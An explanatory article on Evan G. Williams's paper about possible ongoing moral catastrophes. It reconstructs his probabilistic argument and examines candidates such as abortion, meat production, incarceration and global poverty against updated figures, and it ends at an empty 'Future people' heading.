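# Evan G. Williams's examples of possible present-day moral catastrophes

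## What Williams argues and what the examples are for

Evan G. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that Western liberal societies, particularly the United States, are probably guilty of some enormous wrong without recognising it. The paper's list of possible wrongs includes abortion, the slaughter of animals for food, pressure on women to raise children from unplanned pregnancies, the religious indoctrination of children, divorce, unfair policies on taxation or affirmative action, mass imprisonment, neglect of the distant poor and neglect of future people. Each is a candidate, meaning a present practice that would be a moral catastrophe if some disputed moral or factual claim were true, and Williams does not single out any of them as the actual catastrophe.

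That restraint fits Williams's other work. Williams's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists moral uncertainty as a speciality, along with consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. In a 2011 dissertation, *Ethics under moral neutrality*, Williams looked for actions that a very wide range of moral theories would approve, including theories that nobody has yet formulated. In the 2015 paper, Williams similarly asks what a society should do about a grave wrong before anyone has identified it.

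### What counts as a moral catastrophe

Williams starts from slavery and the Holocaust, which were material catastrophes for the victims, who lost their freedom or their lives. Williams distinguishes this from the moral catastrophe suffered by the societies that did the harm, which lost their "moral admirability" and whose descendants look back on them with shame.

Wrongdoing has to meet three conditions to count as a moral catastrophe. It must be serious, and if it harms people, the harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. It must be large in scale, which rules out a single wrongful execution, however tragic. And many members of the society must share responsibility for it. Williams partly blames American slavery on people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced, and the Holocaust on Germans who backed the Nazis for the sake of the economy or out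 of patriotism. Anyone who opposed these evils less actively than they should have also shares the blame. By the same reasoning, a present-day shopper or voter who has never directly harmed anyone could share responsibility for a catastrophe.

Each of Williams's candidates should be a way in which society might be seriously victimising about a million people a year, or doing something comparable in both scale and severity. The benchmark comes from the Holocaust, in which, Williams says, the Nazis killed Jews at roughly that rate. This is about right as an average. *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*, by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, gives a total of six million Jewish dead, and the war in Europe lasted a little under six years, though most of the killing fell in the last four, when the yearly rate was higher. Williams adds that the Holocaust was evil in other ways besides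 its death toll, for instance as an attempted genocide, so the comparison gives a sense of how severe the worry is without requiring every candidate to be fully on a par with it. Allowing "comparable" wrongs also admits victims who may not be people, such as pigs, and wrongs that kill nobody, such as broken promises.

Williams's argument requires that a whole society can be mistaken about morality. Williams therefore assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever a person or society believes, and addresses the paper mainly to fellow realists. A relativist would reply that a society living by its own values has no further standard to meet. Williams rejects this view and also a subtler one, which holds that objective moral facts exist but that people always have an excuse if they could not have known of the obligation they breached.

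Williams answers both positions with the example of a Nazi who sincerely believes that the regime's actions will improve the human condition in the long run. Sincerity might reduce the punishment this person deserves, but their life was still a spectacular moral failure. It also doesn't matter whether the mistake was moral (believing that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus) or factual (believing that all Jews belong to a conspiracy against civilisation). Disputed moral and factual claims can therefore both support a candidate for a present-day moral catastrophe.

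Some philosophers would also find the example unpersuasive. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 62.1 percent of the academic philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26.1 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

### The Inductive Worry and the Disjunctive Worry

Williams argues that almost every past society had grave moral blind spots. Societies oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, started needless wars and routinely tortured prisoners, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. MacAskill (2016), in *Moral Progress and Cause X*, makes the same point with Aristotle, who spent his life thinking about ethics, yet it never occurred to him that keeping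 slaves might be wrong. People today know how much moral progress their values reflect but cannot see how much remains, so they probably have blind spots too. This is the Inductive Worry. Williams says "probably" because some generation may eventually get everything right, but he thinks it naive to assume that a generation whose parents grew up with racial segregation is the one that has.

A person could accept the Inductive Worry without being able to name any doubtful present-day practice. Williams uses the examples in his second argument, the Disjunctive Worry, which depends on there being a great many possible catastrophes.

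A disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B or C", and it can be very probable even when each of its parts is improbable. *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, illustrates this with death: a person's chance of dying from any one specific cause may be quite low, while the chance of dying from one cause or another is high. Williams applies the thought to moral mistakes, and sorts them into seven areas:

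- who has moral standing, that is, whose interests or lives count morally for their own sake;
- what sort of treatment is good or bad for those who have it;
- duties other than avoiding harm, such as keeping promises;
- how to weigh different people's concerns against each other, or against goods such as freedom;
- how to prevent injustice and respond to it;
- which bad situations a society must relieve and which are not its responsibility;
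- how much the living owe to future people, and how best to provide it.

The order matters because Williams introduces most of the areas by supposing that society has got the earlier one right and showing that it could still go badly wrong on the next. Society can also err in more than one direction within an area. A country can redistribute wealth, punish criminals or intervene abroad too much or too little.

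Then comes a short calculation. Take 15 practices, and suppose that a person is 95 percent confident, about each one, that it is not a moral catastrophe. Suppose also that the 15 judgements are independent, so that learning the truth about one would leave the odds on the others unchanged (an assumption that Linch (2019), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, flags in an outline of the paper). The chance that two given practices are both acceptable is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. For five practices it is about 77 percent, for ten about 60 percent, and for all fifteen:

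0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

The person should therefore be only about 46 percent confident that every practice is acceptable, which leaves about a 54 percent chance that at least one is a catastrophe. That chance first exceeds 50 percent at the fourteenth practice.

Williams calls these figures "very conservative" because a full list would have far more than 15 items, some items would deserve much more than 5 percent, and many exclude each other, whereas the calculation treats them as independent. The first two reasons affect the total much more than the third. Doubling the list to 30 items at 5 percent each raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 54 to 79 percent, and keeping 15 items but giving each 10 percent has almost the same effect. Mutual exclusion also raises the total, because the probabilities of items that never overlap add in full, but the gain is slight at these odds. If fourteen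 of the fifteen items formed seven opposed pairs, the total would rise by about one percentage point.

According to Williams, a person can escape this reasoning only by finding some systematic reason why moral catastrophes are impossible, for example by rejecting moral realism. Doubt about realism differs from doubt about any single candidate because a longer list does not reduce it. Someone who gave realism a 50 percent chance of being true, and who thought that nothing could be a moral catastrophe without it, would have to cut the 54 percent to 27 percent. Adding more candidates could never raise the total above 50 percent.

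### Why Williams names no culprit

Williams describes the argument as "non-constructive", a term from mathematics for a proof that something of a certain kind exists without producing an example. For instance, we know that at least two people in any group of 367 share a birthday, since the calendar has only 366 dates, even if we don't know who they are. Williams's argument has the same form, although its conclusion is probable rather than certain. Williams concludes that at least one of society's policies or institutions will likely turn out to be catastrophically immoral, without identifying which one.

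Williams asks readers who think they already know what the catastrophe is to imagine that all their favourite political causes have triumphed and society runs exactly as they think best. He argues that a moral catastrophe would probably still be taking place. This keeps his argument from becoming one side of an existing dispute. An animal campaigner can remove meat-eating from the list of possible catastrophes, and an opponent of abortion can remove abortion, but both still have to consider the rest.

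The argument also doesn't require anyone to believe that a particular candidate is a catastrophe. The calculation gives each candidate a 5 percent chance, and a person who accepts that figure thinks the candidate is almost certainly not one. A citizen can therefore be confident in each policy taken singly and still think it more likely than not that at least one is terribly wrong. This can look paradoxical, but an author may similarly stand by every sentence of a long book and still expect to find a mistake in it somewhere. Arguing for one candidate until its slim chance became a near certainty would add little to the Disjunctive Worry.

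Some of the candidates also contradict one another, so nobody could consistently assert them all, but a person can consistently give each one some small probability. Williams suggests that society may be punishing criminals more harshly than they deserve, or more leniently than their victims deserve. It may be fighting too many foreign wars and killing people without justification, or fighting too few and leaving oppressed peoples under tyranny. Williams also lists abortion as a possible equivalent of murder and, on the assumption that it is not, the burdens women accept to avoid it as a possible catastrophe.

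Williams words his candidates conditionally. Abortion is an example of a mistake about moral standing "if it turns out that" killing a fetus is as serious as murdering an adult. The item on religious upbringing depends on whether the biologist Richard Dawkins "turns out to be right" about the damage it can do to children, and the one on divorce begins with "suppose". The claims Williams makes outright are usually about quantities, such as the number of prisoners, of animals or of people in desperate poverty. He uses "if" or "could" for the moral claim that would make these numbers counts of victims. Repeating a figure without its condition therefore attributes to Williams an accusation he did not make.

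The list is also incomplete. Williams names only three of the fifteen propositions in the calculation (on abortion, imprisonment and world poverty) before an "and so on". The paper discusses only one of the seven areas of possible error, moral standing, in detail. Williams calls the list "far from exhaustive" and refers the reader to the syllabuses of applied ethics courses for more. Even those might omit the real wrong, which could be an issue nobody has raised. As an example, Williams suggests in a footnote that each human brain may contain a second, subordinate consciousness that no one has noticed. If the actual catastrophe is that unexpected, naming the most plausible of the familiar candidates would lead people to look in the wrong place.

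The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on identifying which candidate is a real catastrophe. Williams considers hedging, which means acting to reduce the harm done if a moral view one doubts turns out to be true. For example, someone unsure whether animals matter morally might become vegan. Hedging can make sense for a single candidate, but it fails for the list as a whole. When two candidates call for opposite actions, neither action is safe. Candidates can also compete for resources, since money a society spends on conserving the environment can't also feed the starving. Finally, hedging can't guard against wrongs that nobody has thought of.

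Williams looks instead for measures that would help whichever possible catastrophe proved to be real. To end a catastrophe, a society must recognise it and be able to change course. It should therefore treat intellectual progress, in both science and ethics, as an urgent moral priority, save resources, and keep its institutions easy to change. Because the unknown wrong may be as grave as slavery, Williams thinks these preparations could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war.

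Williams uses the Corwin Amendment as an example of what to avoid. The US Congress passed it in 1861 to try to hold the Union together. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have restored that power. Williams argues that even defenders of slavery should have opposed it, because they should have allowed for the chance that they were wrong.

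## Candidates that depend on who has moral standing

Williams works through only one area, moral standing, where different views about who has it lead to different candidates. If every human organism has a right to life, abortion is a candidate. If sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, is what counts, the slaughter of animals for food is a candidate. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, Williams turns to the women who bear and raise unplanned children because their culture taught them they should. The last case is the hidden second mind that Williams describes in a footnote.

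These cases can be compared by a break-even weight, the fraction of an adult's murder that each act would have to equal for a year's total to match a million murders. On current US figures, it is about 89 percent for an abortion, 0.8 percent for killing a pig and 0.01 percent for killing a chicken. Williams sets the million-a-year benchmark only as an order of magnitude, so a candidate that misses it by a modest margin still belongs on the list.

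### Abortion

Williams writes that if opponents of abortion are right that all human organisms have as much right to life as people do, the United States has tolerated "the equivalent of about a million murders every year" for four decades. He was writing in 2015, so the period begins around 1973, when the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in Roe v. Wade. The number of abortions was well above a million in some of those years. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, estimates that it peaked at slightly over 1.6 million in 1990.

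The Supreme Court overturned Roe in 2022, and by the end of 2025 thirteen states had banned abortion with only limited exceptions. The national number of abortions has still risen. In a March 2026 report, the Guttmacher Institute estimates that US clinicians provided 1,126,000 abortions in 2025, the most since 2009. A separate count, the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026), puts the total at 1.13 million, according to Ms. Magazine's *Abortion Rates Continue to Climb as Telehealth Reshapes Post-Dobbs America* (2026). The true number is higher, because the Guttmacher estimate leaves out pills that women obtain from foreign websites or community networks. Williams's round figure of one million therefore still holds. His word "tolerated" fits less well than it did, at least for the states with bans, although clinicians elsewhere provided about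 91,000 abortions to residents of those states by telehealth in 2025.

Counting abortion as a moral catastrophe also requires a reason to think that killing a fetus is as serious as killing an adult. Williams notes that the reason need not apply to all human organisms, only to those with "potential futures like our own", an idea he takes from the philosopher Don Marquis.

*Why Abortion is Immoral* (Marquis, 1989) starts by asking what makes it wrong to kill an ordinary adult, which everyone condemns. Marquis concludes that it is wrong because it deprives the victim of all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of their life. He rejects two other explanations. Killing brutalises the killer only because the act is already hideous, and the loss to friends and family can't explain why killing a hermit is also wrong. His own account would explain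 why killing is among the worst of crimes, and why people dying of cancer think their early death is a very bad thing for them. But a typical fetus has the same sort of future ahead of it as a young child has. If the loss of that future is enough to make killing an adult seriously wrong, it is also enough to make killing a fetus seriously wrong.

The argument does not depend on whether a fetus is a person. It implies that killing intelligent aliens would be wrong if their futures resembled ours, and it does not imply that euthanasia is wrong for someone who faces only pain and despair and wishes to die. Marquis also counts it as a merit that the argument directly explains why killing infants is wrong, which is hard to explain with theories based on personhood. He concludes that the presumption against abortion is as strong as the presumption against killing an adult, and that only the most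 compelling reasons could override it. He leaves aside the hard cases, such as pregnancy after rape and abortion before implantation.

Williams's calculation reaches the benchmark only if an abortion is nearly as serious as the murder of an adult. If it were half as serious, the 2025 figure would be equivalent to about 560,000 murders, a little over half the benchmark.

Marquis assumes without argument that the morality of abortion depends on whether a fetus is the sort of being it is seriously wrong to kill. Someone can accept what he says about lost futures and still reject his conclusion if they think a woman may refuse the use of her body even to a being with a full right to life.

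Other critics accept the assumption but dispute that the embryo suffers a loss. The philosopher Paul Bassen argued that an embryo cannot be a victim because it has no mental life. Marquis replies with the case of a person who is totally unconscious for a month after an accident and then recovers. Killing that person during the month would surely victimise them, although they have no mental life at the time. Williams uses the same comparison in his summary of Marquis, asking why, if it is wrong to kill an unconscious person who would wake up later, it is not wrong to kill an embryo that would.

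The main reply comes from Jeff McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). As *Abortion, Time-Relative Interests, and Futures Like Ours* explains, McMahan holds that the wrongness of a killing depends on the value of the future the victim loses and on the psychological unity there would have been between the victim now and the same individual later. An unconscious adult has memories, plans and a character that would resume on waking, but an early embryo has no psychology to connect it to the person it would become. The blog post *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) concludes that early abortion does no harm, while death harms a later fetus or a newborn at least slightly.

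If McMahan is right, then of the million abortions a year, only those that happen late enough for the fetus to have some psychology count, and even these count for much less than murders. But his account also implies that a newborn loses little by dying, so he needs some further reason why killing a baby is as wrong as nearly everyone believes. Killing the unconscious adult is wrong on both theories, so that example cannot show which is right.

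Another worry is that Marquis's argument proves too much, because contraception also prevents valuable futures. Marquis replies that contraception has no victim. Before fertilisation, he argues, there are hundreds of millions of sperm and one egg but no actual combination of them that could lose a future, and it would be arbitrary to pick the egg or any one sperm as the victim. Alastair Norcross challenges this reply in *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception* (1990), focusing on the sperm and egg together as the most promising candidate for a victim. If Norcross is right, Marquis has to condemn contraception along with abortion, and many readers would rather reject his argument than accept that.

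### Animals killed for food

Marquis leaves open whether his argument extends to animals. Some mammals may have futures enough like ours to make killing them seriously wrong, but he does not say how similar their futures must be. A society could therefore be wrong about both abortion and meat for the same reason. Williams presents the two as mistakes in different directions because he ties moral standing to being human, or having a human kind of future, in the case of abortion, and to sentience in the case of meat.

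Williams illustrates the animal case with pigs. Suppose that a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and that the wrongness of killing something is proportional to how conscious it is. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year, so:

100,000,000 × 1/100 = 1,000,000

On these assumptions, a year's slaughter is as bad as killing a million people. The calculation depends on both the first assumption, which is about pigs, and the second, which is about morality. Williams makes the same point with dolphins. If it is always wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily, people still have to discover that dolphins are self-aware, that certain fishing nets kill dolphins, and that people can feed themselves without those nets.

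The number of pigs slaughtered each year has grown since Williams wrote. The US Department of Agriculture counted 128.3 million in 2025, including those slaughtered on farms (*Livestock Slaughter 2025 Summary*, 2026). It also counted 9.69 billion chickens, including only those slaughtered under federal inspection (*Poultry Slaughter 2025 Summary*, 2026). Dividing a million by each total gives the break-even weight per animal.

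| Animal | Number slaughtered in 2025 | Break-even weight per animal | Equivalent in people if each animal counts for 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 9.69 billion | 1/9,685 (0.01%) | 96.9 million |
| Turkeys | 191 million | 1/191 (0.5%) | 1.9 million |
| Pigs | 128.3 million | 1/128 (0.8%) | 1.3 million |
| Cattle, excluding calves | 29.9 million | 1/30 (3.3%) | 299,000 |

If a pig counts for a hundredth of a person, as Williams guesses, the yearly slaughter of pigs is only just over the benchmark. At one two-hundredth, it would be equivalent to about 640,000 people, which is below the benchmark. The total for chickens would be nearly ten times the benchmark even if a chicken counted for only a thousandth of a person. Pigs are probably still the more persuasive example, because many people find it easier to believe that a pig has a rich mental life.

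The assumption that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness matters as much as the figure of a hundredth. If wrongness instead rose with the square of consciousness, a being with a hundredth of human consciousness would count for a ten-thousandth of a person. The pigs killed each year would then be equivalent to about 12,800 people, far below the benchmark, and the chickens, if they were as conscious as pigs, to about 970,000. Williams does not show that the relation is linear, but his argument needs only the possibility that it is, or that killing animals is even worse than a linear relation implies.

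Williams thinks the worse possibility is that rights do not come in degrees, and that a pig is above a single threshold for having them. He cites Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), which argues that the threshold is being the "experiencing subject of a life", which roughly means having a life that can go well or badly for the one who lives it. If every being above the threshold has an equal right to life, a pig's lower intelligence does not weaken its right, and the United States violates that right 128 million times a year in pigs alone. If the threshold is too high for any pig to reach, the number is zero. The exact degree of a pig's consciousness, on which the first calculation depends, matters here only if it determines whether the pig is above the threshold.

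A meat-eater could escape both versions by denying that animals have any standing of their own. Kant held that we have no direct duties to animals because they are not persons, and that cruelty to them is wrong because it hardens us towards other people. Marquis finds this unconvincing, because if animals were no more persons than crabgrass or stones, there would be no reason for someone who is hard on animals to become hard on people. He thinks it more plausible that hurting an animal is wrong for the same reason as hurting a human, namely that it causes suffering.

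That reply supports giving weight to animals' pain, which is a separate question from whether killing them is wrong. Williams's pig calculation counts deaths and leaves out how the animals lived. Someone who thinks painless slaughter does a pig no wrong could reject the calculation and still regard farming as a candidate because of what animals suffer beforehand. Some writers call factory farming an actual catastrophe, without conditions.

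Williams considers what a change to a vegan society would require. Half a million people in the American meat-processing industry would need new work, farmers would have to replace feed crops with vegetables, and households would have to learn to cook adequate meals without meat. He thinks only a society able to absorb such short-term losses could make the change, even if vegan farming later proved more efficient.

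### Unplanned pregnancies carried to term

Williams next supposes that neither fetuses nor animals are morally significant. Society could still be responsible for a catastrophe, he suggests, because of its effect on "the million or so women" who become pregnant by accident each year and choose to bear and raise the child. Many give up plans for careers, education or marriage. Williams presumes they do so because they grew up believing it was the right thing to do. If that belief is false, the culture that taught it to them shares responsibility for upending their lives.

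This candidate is the direct opposite of the abortion candidate. If a fetus has a full right to life, the culture has taught these women correctly, and if it has none, the million abortions are not murders. On a middle view such as McMahan's, a society could make some of each mistake by being too relaxed about late abortions and making women feel guilty about early ones that harm nobody.

Williams gives no source for the million, but later estimates support it. In *Updated Methodology to Estimate Overall and Unintended Pregnancy Rates*, Rossen, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) estimate that there were 5,507,000 US pregnancies in 2019 and that 41.6 percent of them, about 2.3 million, were unintended. They also estimate that 13.1 percent of all pregnancies ended in abortion, and assume that 95 percent of those were unintended. Subtracting the unintended pregnancies that ended in abortion leaves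 about 1.6 million that ended in a birth or in a loss such as a miscarriage. If these ended in loss as often as other pregnancies that were not aborted, about 1.2 million ended in a birth.

But the category is broader than Williams's description. Rossen and colleagues count a pregnancy as unintended if the woman did not want it or if it came too soon, so the total includes women who hoped to have a child a year or two later. Many others may have been glad of the surprise. To reach a million victims, about four in five of the 1.2 million would need to have continued the pregnancy because of a mistaken belief or cultural pressure, and Williams presumes this motive without giving evidence. Women with unintended births are also a minority of all mothers. Guzzo (2021) found in a national survey that most births in every period came on time.

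The severity is also doubtful. Years of unwanted responsibility for a child can change the course of a life, but few people would think this as bad as losing one's life. By Williams's conditions, this candidate is weaker than abortion or the killing of animals, unless each case is very serious or the real number is much larger than a million.

US abortion law has also changed since 2015. Williams writes about women who "choose" to continue their pregnancies under the influence of their upbringing. In the thirteen states with near-total bans, a woman who cannot travel or obtain pills may have no choice. In her case the pressure comes from the law, and legislators and their voters are more clearly responsible for it.

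### A second mind in each brain

Williams suspects that the reader "has probably never even contemplated" his last example, which concerns the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. People usually assume that it helps the hemispheres produce a single consciousness. Williams asks whether it might instead connect two, allowing a dominant consciousness in one hemisphere to give orders to a subordinate one in the other and receive information from it. In the worst case, there are 300 million human slaves in America, one in nearly every head, and nobody has done anything about their "frustration, boredom, and oppression".

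The idea comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy. In the best-known experiments, a researcher briefly showed such a patient a word on the left side of the visual field, so that the signals went to the right hemisphere. The patient, speaking with the left hemisphere, reported seeing nothing. Yet the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out the object the word named. Some researchers concluded that each hemisphere had its own mind, though others dispute this.

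For the philosophical discussion, Williams cites Thomas Nagel's article *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971). Nagel himself doubted that split-brain patients have any whole number of minds, including two. For the neurological evidence, Williams cites Joseph Bogen's 1986 review, *Mental Duality in the Intact Brain*.

The hardest step is showing that the "intact" brain of Bogen's title contains two minds. Even if a split-brain patient has two minds, the operation may have created the second by cutting off communication between the hemispheres. Williams's catastrophe requires the second mind to exist in people who have never had surgery, and to be unhappy with its position. A subordinate consciousness that shared the dominant one's experiences and aims might have nothing to complain about.

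Each of these steps lowers the odds, but Williams uses the example only to illustrate his claim that the chance of some unnoticed catastrophe is "non-negligible". Unlike the others, this example requires no change in anyone's moral views. People disagree about whether fetuses and pigs have moral standing, but hardly anyone would deny it to a conscious human mind that could be bored and frustrated. A discovery in neuroscience could therefore be enough to reveal 300 million victims.

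Blame is harder to assign, because nobody decided to enslave the second mind or knows how to free it. Williams allows that failing to notice these victims would be a partial excuse, but he doubts it would be a complete one, because the evidence that Nagel and Bogen discuss has been available for decades.

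## Candidates that depend on what we owe to other people

In the other six areas of possible error, most candidates depend on what we owe to people whose moral standing hardly anyone denies, such as children, prisoners and the distant poor. Williams gives one or two examples for each area and mostly leaves the reader to work out how errors there would reach the million-a-year benchmark.

### Children, promises and fair shares

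A society can care about its children and still be wrong about what is good for them. Williams's example is religious indoctrination, which Richard Dawkins compares to child abuse in *The God Delusion* (2006). Dawkins objects especially to teaching young children that hell is real. American women give birth to about 3.6 million children a year, so such teaching would meet the benchmark for a catastrophe only if it seriously harmed more than a quarter of them. Many adults remember a religious childhood fondly, which makes that proportion hard to believe, although people may not recognise damage from an upbringing they still endorse. Society could also be making the opposite mistake. If salvation depends on belief, parents who raise their children without religion expose them to a much greater harm than the fear of hell.

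Williams gives divorce as an example, writing that more than 800,000 American couples divorce each year after solemnly promising to stay together until death. This would be a catastrophe if the duty to keep promises mattered about as much as the duty not to harm people. In ordinary morality, the duty not to harm matters more. Breaking a friend's arm, for example, is a much more serious wrong than breaking a promise to meet them. The figure may also overstate the number of broken promises, because a person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it. A couple who both want to part arguably break no promise, so only divorces that one spouse opposed would count, unless the vows also bind the couple to God or to their children.

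Society might also weigh people's claims unjustly, or give too little weight to something else, such as freedom. Williams mentions affirmative action, taxation and the redistribution of wealth. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour. If he was right, every rich country wrongs most of its workers in this way, but if egalitarians are right, the same tax systems leave millions of poor people without money that is properly theirs. Affirmative action might wrong the applicants it passes over, and its absence might wrong people whom past discrimination still holds back. The US moved from the first risk towards the second in 2023, when its Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at almost all colleges. All these policies affect enough people to be candidates, but it is harder to show that any injustice in them is severe enough. Few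 people would say that a somewhat unfair tax bill is closer to slavery than to inconvenience.

### Prisons

Williams calculates that at least one and a half million American prisoners would be free if the country's incarceration rate were as low as that of the United Kingdom, Canada or Mexico. He calls this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" from the World Prison Brief, an online database of prison statistics. He does not show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct.

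World Prison Brief's *United States of America* page gives 1,833,700 prisoners in 2023, or 542 for every 100,000 people. World Prison Brief's *Mexico* page gives a rate of 192. At Mexico's rate, the United States would hold only 192/542 of its present prisoners, and the number who would be free is:

1,833,700 × (1 − 192/542) ≈ 1,184,000

The table shows the same calculation using the rates on World Prison Brief's *United Kingdom* page, which covers England and Wales, and its *Canada* page. The last column uses rates from around 2012, to match the edition of the database that Williams cites.

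| Country whose rate the US would match | Latest prisoners per 100,000 people | US prisoners who would be free | The same sum for around 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 192 | 1.18 million | 1.59 million |
| England and Wales | 138 | 1.37 million | 1.75 million |
| Canada | 98 | 1.50 million | 1.86 million |

The older figures explain the words "at least". Mexico had the highest rate of the three countries, so comparing the US with Mexico gives the smallest number of extra American prisoners, a little over one and a half million. That number has since fallen to about 1.2 million, mainly because the US prison population shrank by 18 percent between 2012 and 2023. Using the newest official count of local jails would hardly change the result, since Zeng (2026), in *Jail Inmates in 2024*, reports 658,700 inmates in mid-2024, down from 664,200 a year earlier.

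A gap between two countries' imprisonment rates does not show that anyone is in prison unjustly. The United States has more murders per head than Canada or Britain, so part of the gap may reflect more serious crime. Mexico has even more murders per head, but its police and courts leave most crimes unpunished, so its low imprisonment rate may itself be a failing. To count the surplus prisoners as victims, one has to add the moral claim that they do not deserve imprisonment, or that it does too little good to justify what it does to them.

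Anyone who accepts the full 1.2 million must also think that many people convicted of violent offences should be free. *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner 2026), an annual survey by the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass imprisonment, finds that 47 percent of people in US prisons and jails are there for offences that the law classes as violent. If the country released everyone else, it would still hold about 860,000 people, or 255 per 100,000, well above Mexico's rate. Releasing some of these people is easier to accept because some states class purse-snatching or the theft of drugs as violent. Releasing only the people held for drug offences would free about 362,000.

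Some philosophers think the comparison with other countries sets too low a standard. Luke Maring argues that prison is intolerably cruel and that a society may use it only as a last resort, after investing in schools, anti-poverty programmes and other ways of making imprisonment unnecessary. If no country has yet done enough of this, Canada's prisoners are victims too, and the number of American victims is closer to 1.8 million than to 1.2 million.

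The severity of the wrong is less certain than its scale. The prison figures cover the people held at one time, many of whom will still be there a year later, whereas a million murders a year have a million new victims each year. If a year in prison is as bad as losing a year of life, and a typical murder victim loses 40 years of life, then 1.18 million years of unjust imprisonment are equivalent to about 30,000 murders, far below the benchmark of a million. The case is much stronger if imprisonment is compared with slavery, which also takes away people's liberty while leaving them alive. Williams names slavery alongside death as his standard of serious harm.

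The opposite error, excessive leniency, would be a catastrophe only if some form of retributivism (the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did) is true and the state owes that punishment to the victims. Sawyer and colleagues maintain that victims do not want more incarceration. A retributivist could answer that what victims deserve does not depend on what they ask for. Williams treats excessive harshness and excessive leniency as mutually exclusive, which is true of any single prison sentence, but a country can make both errors at once. The United States could be holding drug offenders for too long while most rapists never go to prison.

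### The distant poor

Williams next considers bad situations that a society may have a duty to relieve even if it did not cause them. He writes that over a billion people are "desperately-poor or horribly-oppressed" and that "we" could give them much more aid. For the moral argument, he refers to Peter Singer's article *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which Singer wrote in response to the refugee crisis in East Bengal, now Bangladesh.

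Singer starts from the premises that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, because the clothes matter so much less than the child's life. Singer then argues that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or in Bengal, or whether a million other people could also help. Singer concludes that people in rich countries who spend money on luxuries when it could save lives are failing in a duty, not just passing up a chance to be generous.

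Many critics object that Singer's principle asks too much. There is always another child to save, so the principle seems to require people to keep giving until they are nearly as badly off as those they help. Singer accepts this conclusion and replies that the failure of most people to live up to a principle does not make it false. He also offers a weaker version, in which people must give only until they would have to sacrifice something morally significant, and thinks even this would transform the way rich societies live. The weaker version is enough for Williams's candidate, which requires only that rich countries should give much more than they do. According to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, the main donor governments gave 0.26 percent of their combined national income in 2025. They could give several times as much before anyone had to make a large sacrifice.

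A more serious difficulty for Williams's comparison with the Holocaust is that failing to save someone is not the same as killing them. Most people think a passer-by who lets the child drown has acted terribly, but not as badly as one who pushes the child in. But the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number of people living on less than three dollars a day at 811 million, about one person in ten. Even if neglecting one of them for a year were only 1/811 as serious as a murder, the total would still reach the benchmark.

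Those 811 million are fewer than Williams's billion, but his figure also includes the oppressed, many of whom are not poor. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people below the three-dollar line in 1990 at about 2.3 billion. Most of the fall since then came from economic growth in East and South Asia, which somewhat weakens the idea that the poor depend on foreign generosity. But the share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019, and the World Bank expects the number of people in extreme poverty to be higher in 2030 than it is now unless growth per head speeds up.

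Since Williams wrote, rich countries have moved further from what Singer asks. Their aid fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall the OECD has recorded. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, attributes 70 percent of the fall to the United States and projects a further drop of 6.9 percent in 2026. The poorest places face the deepest cuts. Direct aid from donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 percent in 2025, and the OECD projects that health aid worldwide will fall by 29 to 46 percent between 2024 and 2026. Shrinking economies are not the cause, since aid would have grown by 1.4 percent in 2026 if donors had kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025.

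*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Global Health*, projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if aid continues its downward trend, and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. The lower projection is more than 1.5 million deaths a year, which is above the benchmark even without counting poverty itself as a harm. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* reports that the Center for Global Development, a think tank, reached a similar figure for US cuts alone, 1.6 million deaths a year.

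All these numbers come from models. According to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, the *Lancet Global Health* study used data from 93 low- and middle-income countries and found that higher aid was associated with 23 percent lower mortality between 2002 and 2021. Aid may not have caused all of that difference, and the future death toll depends partly on how much of the lost money the recipients' governments replace. Even if the true number were a third lower than the study's 9.4 million, it would still be about a million deaths a year.

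The cuts also make it harder to rely on the distinction between killing and failing to save. A government that stops paying for a clinic's malaria drugs is withdrawing help that patients had come to depend on, which seems worse than never having offered it. Defenders of the cuts can reply that aid was always a gift, and that ending it leaves people no worse off than if they had never received it. But a patient who could have found treatment elsewhere if the free drugs had never been offered may be worse off.

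### Future people

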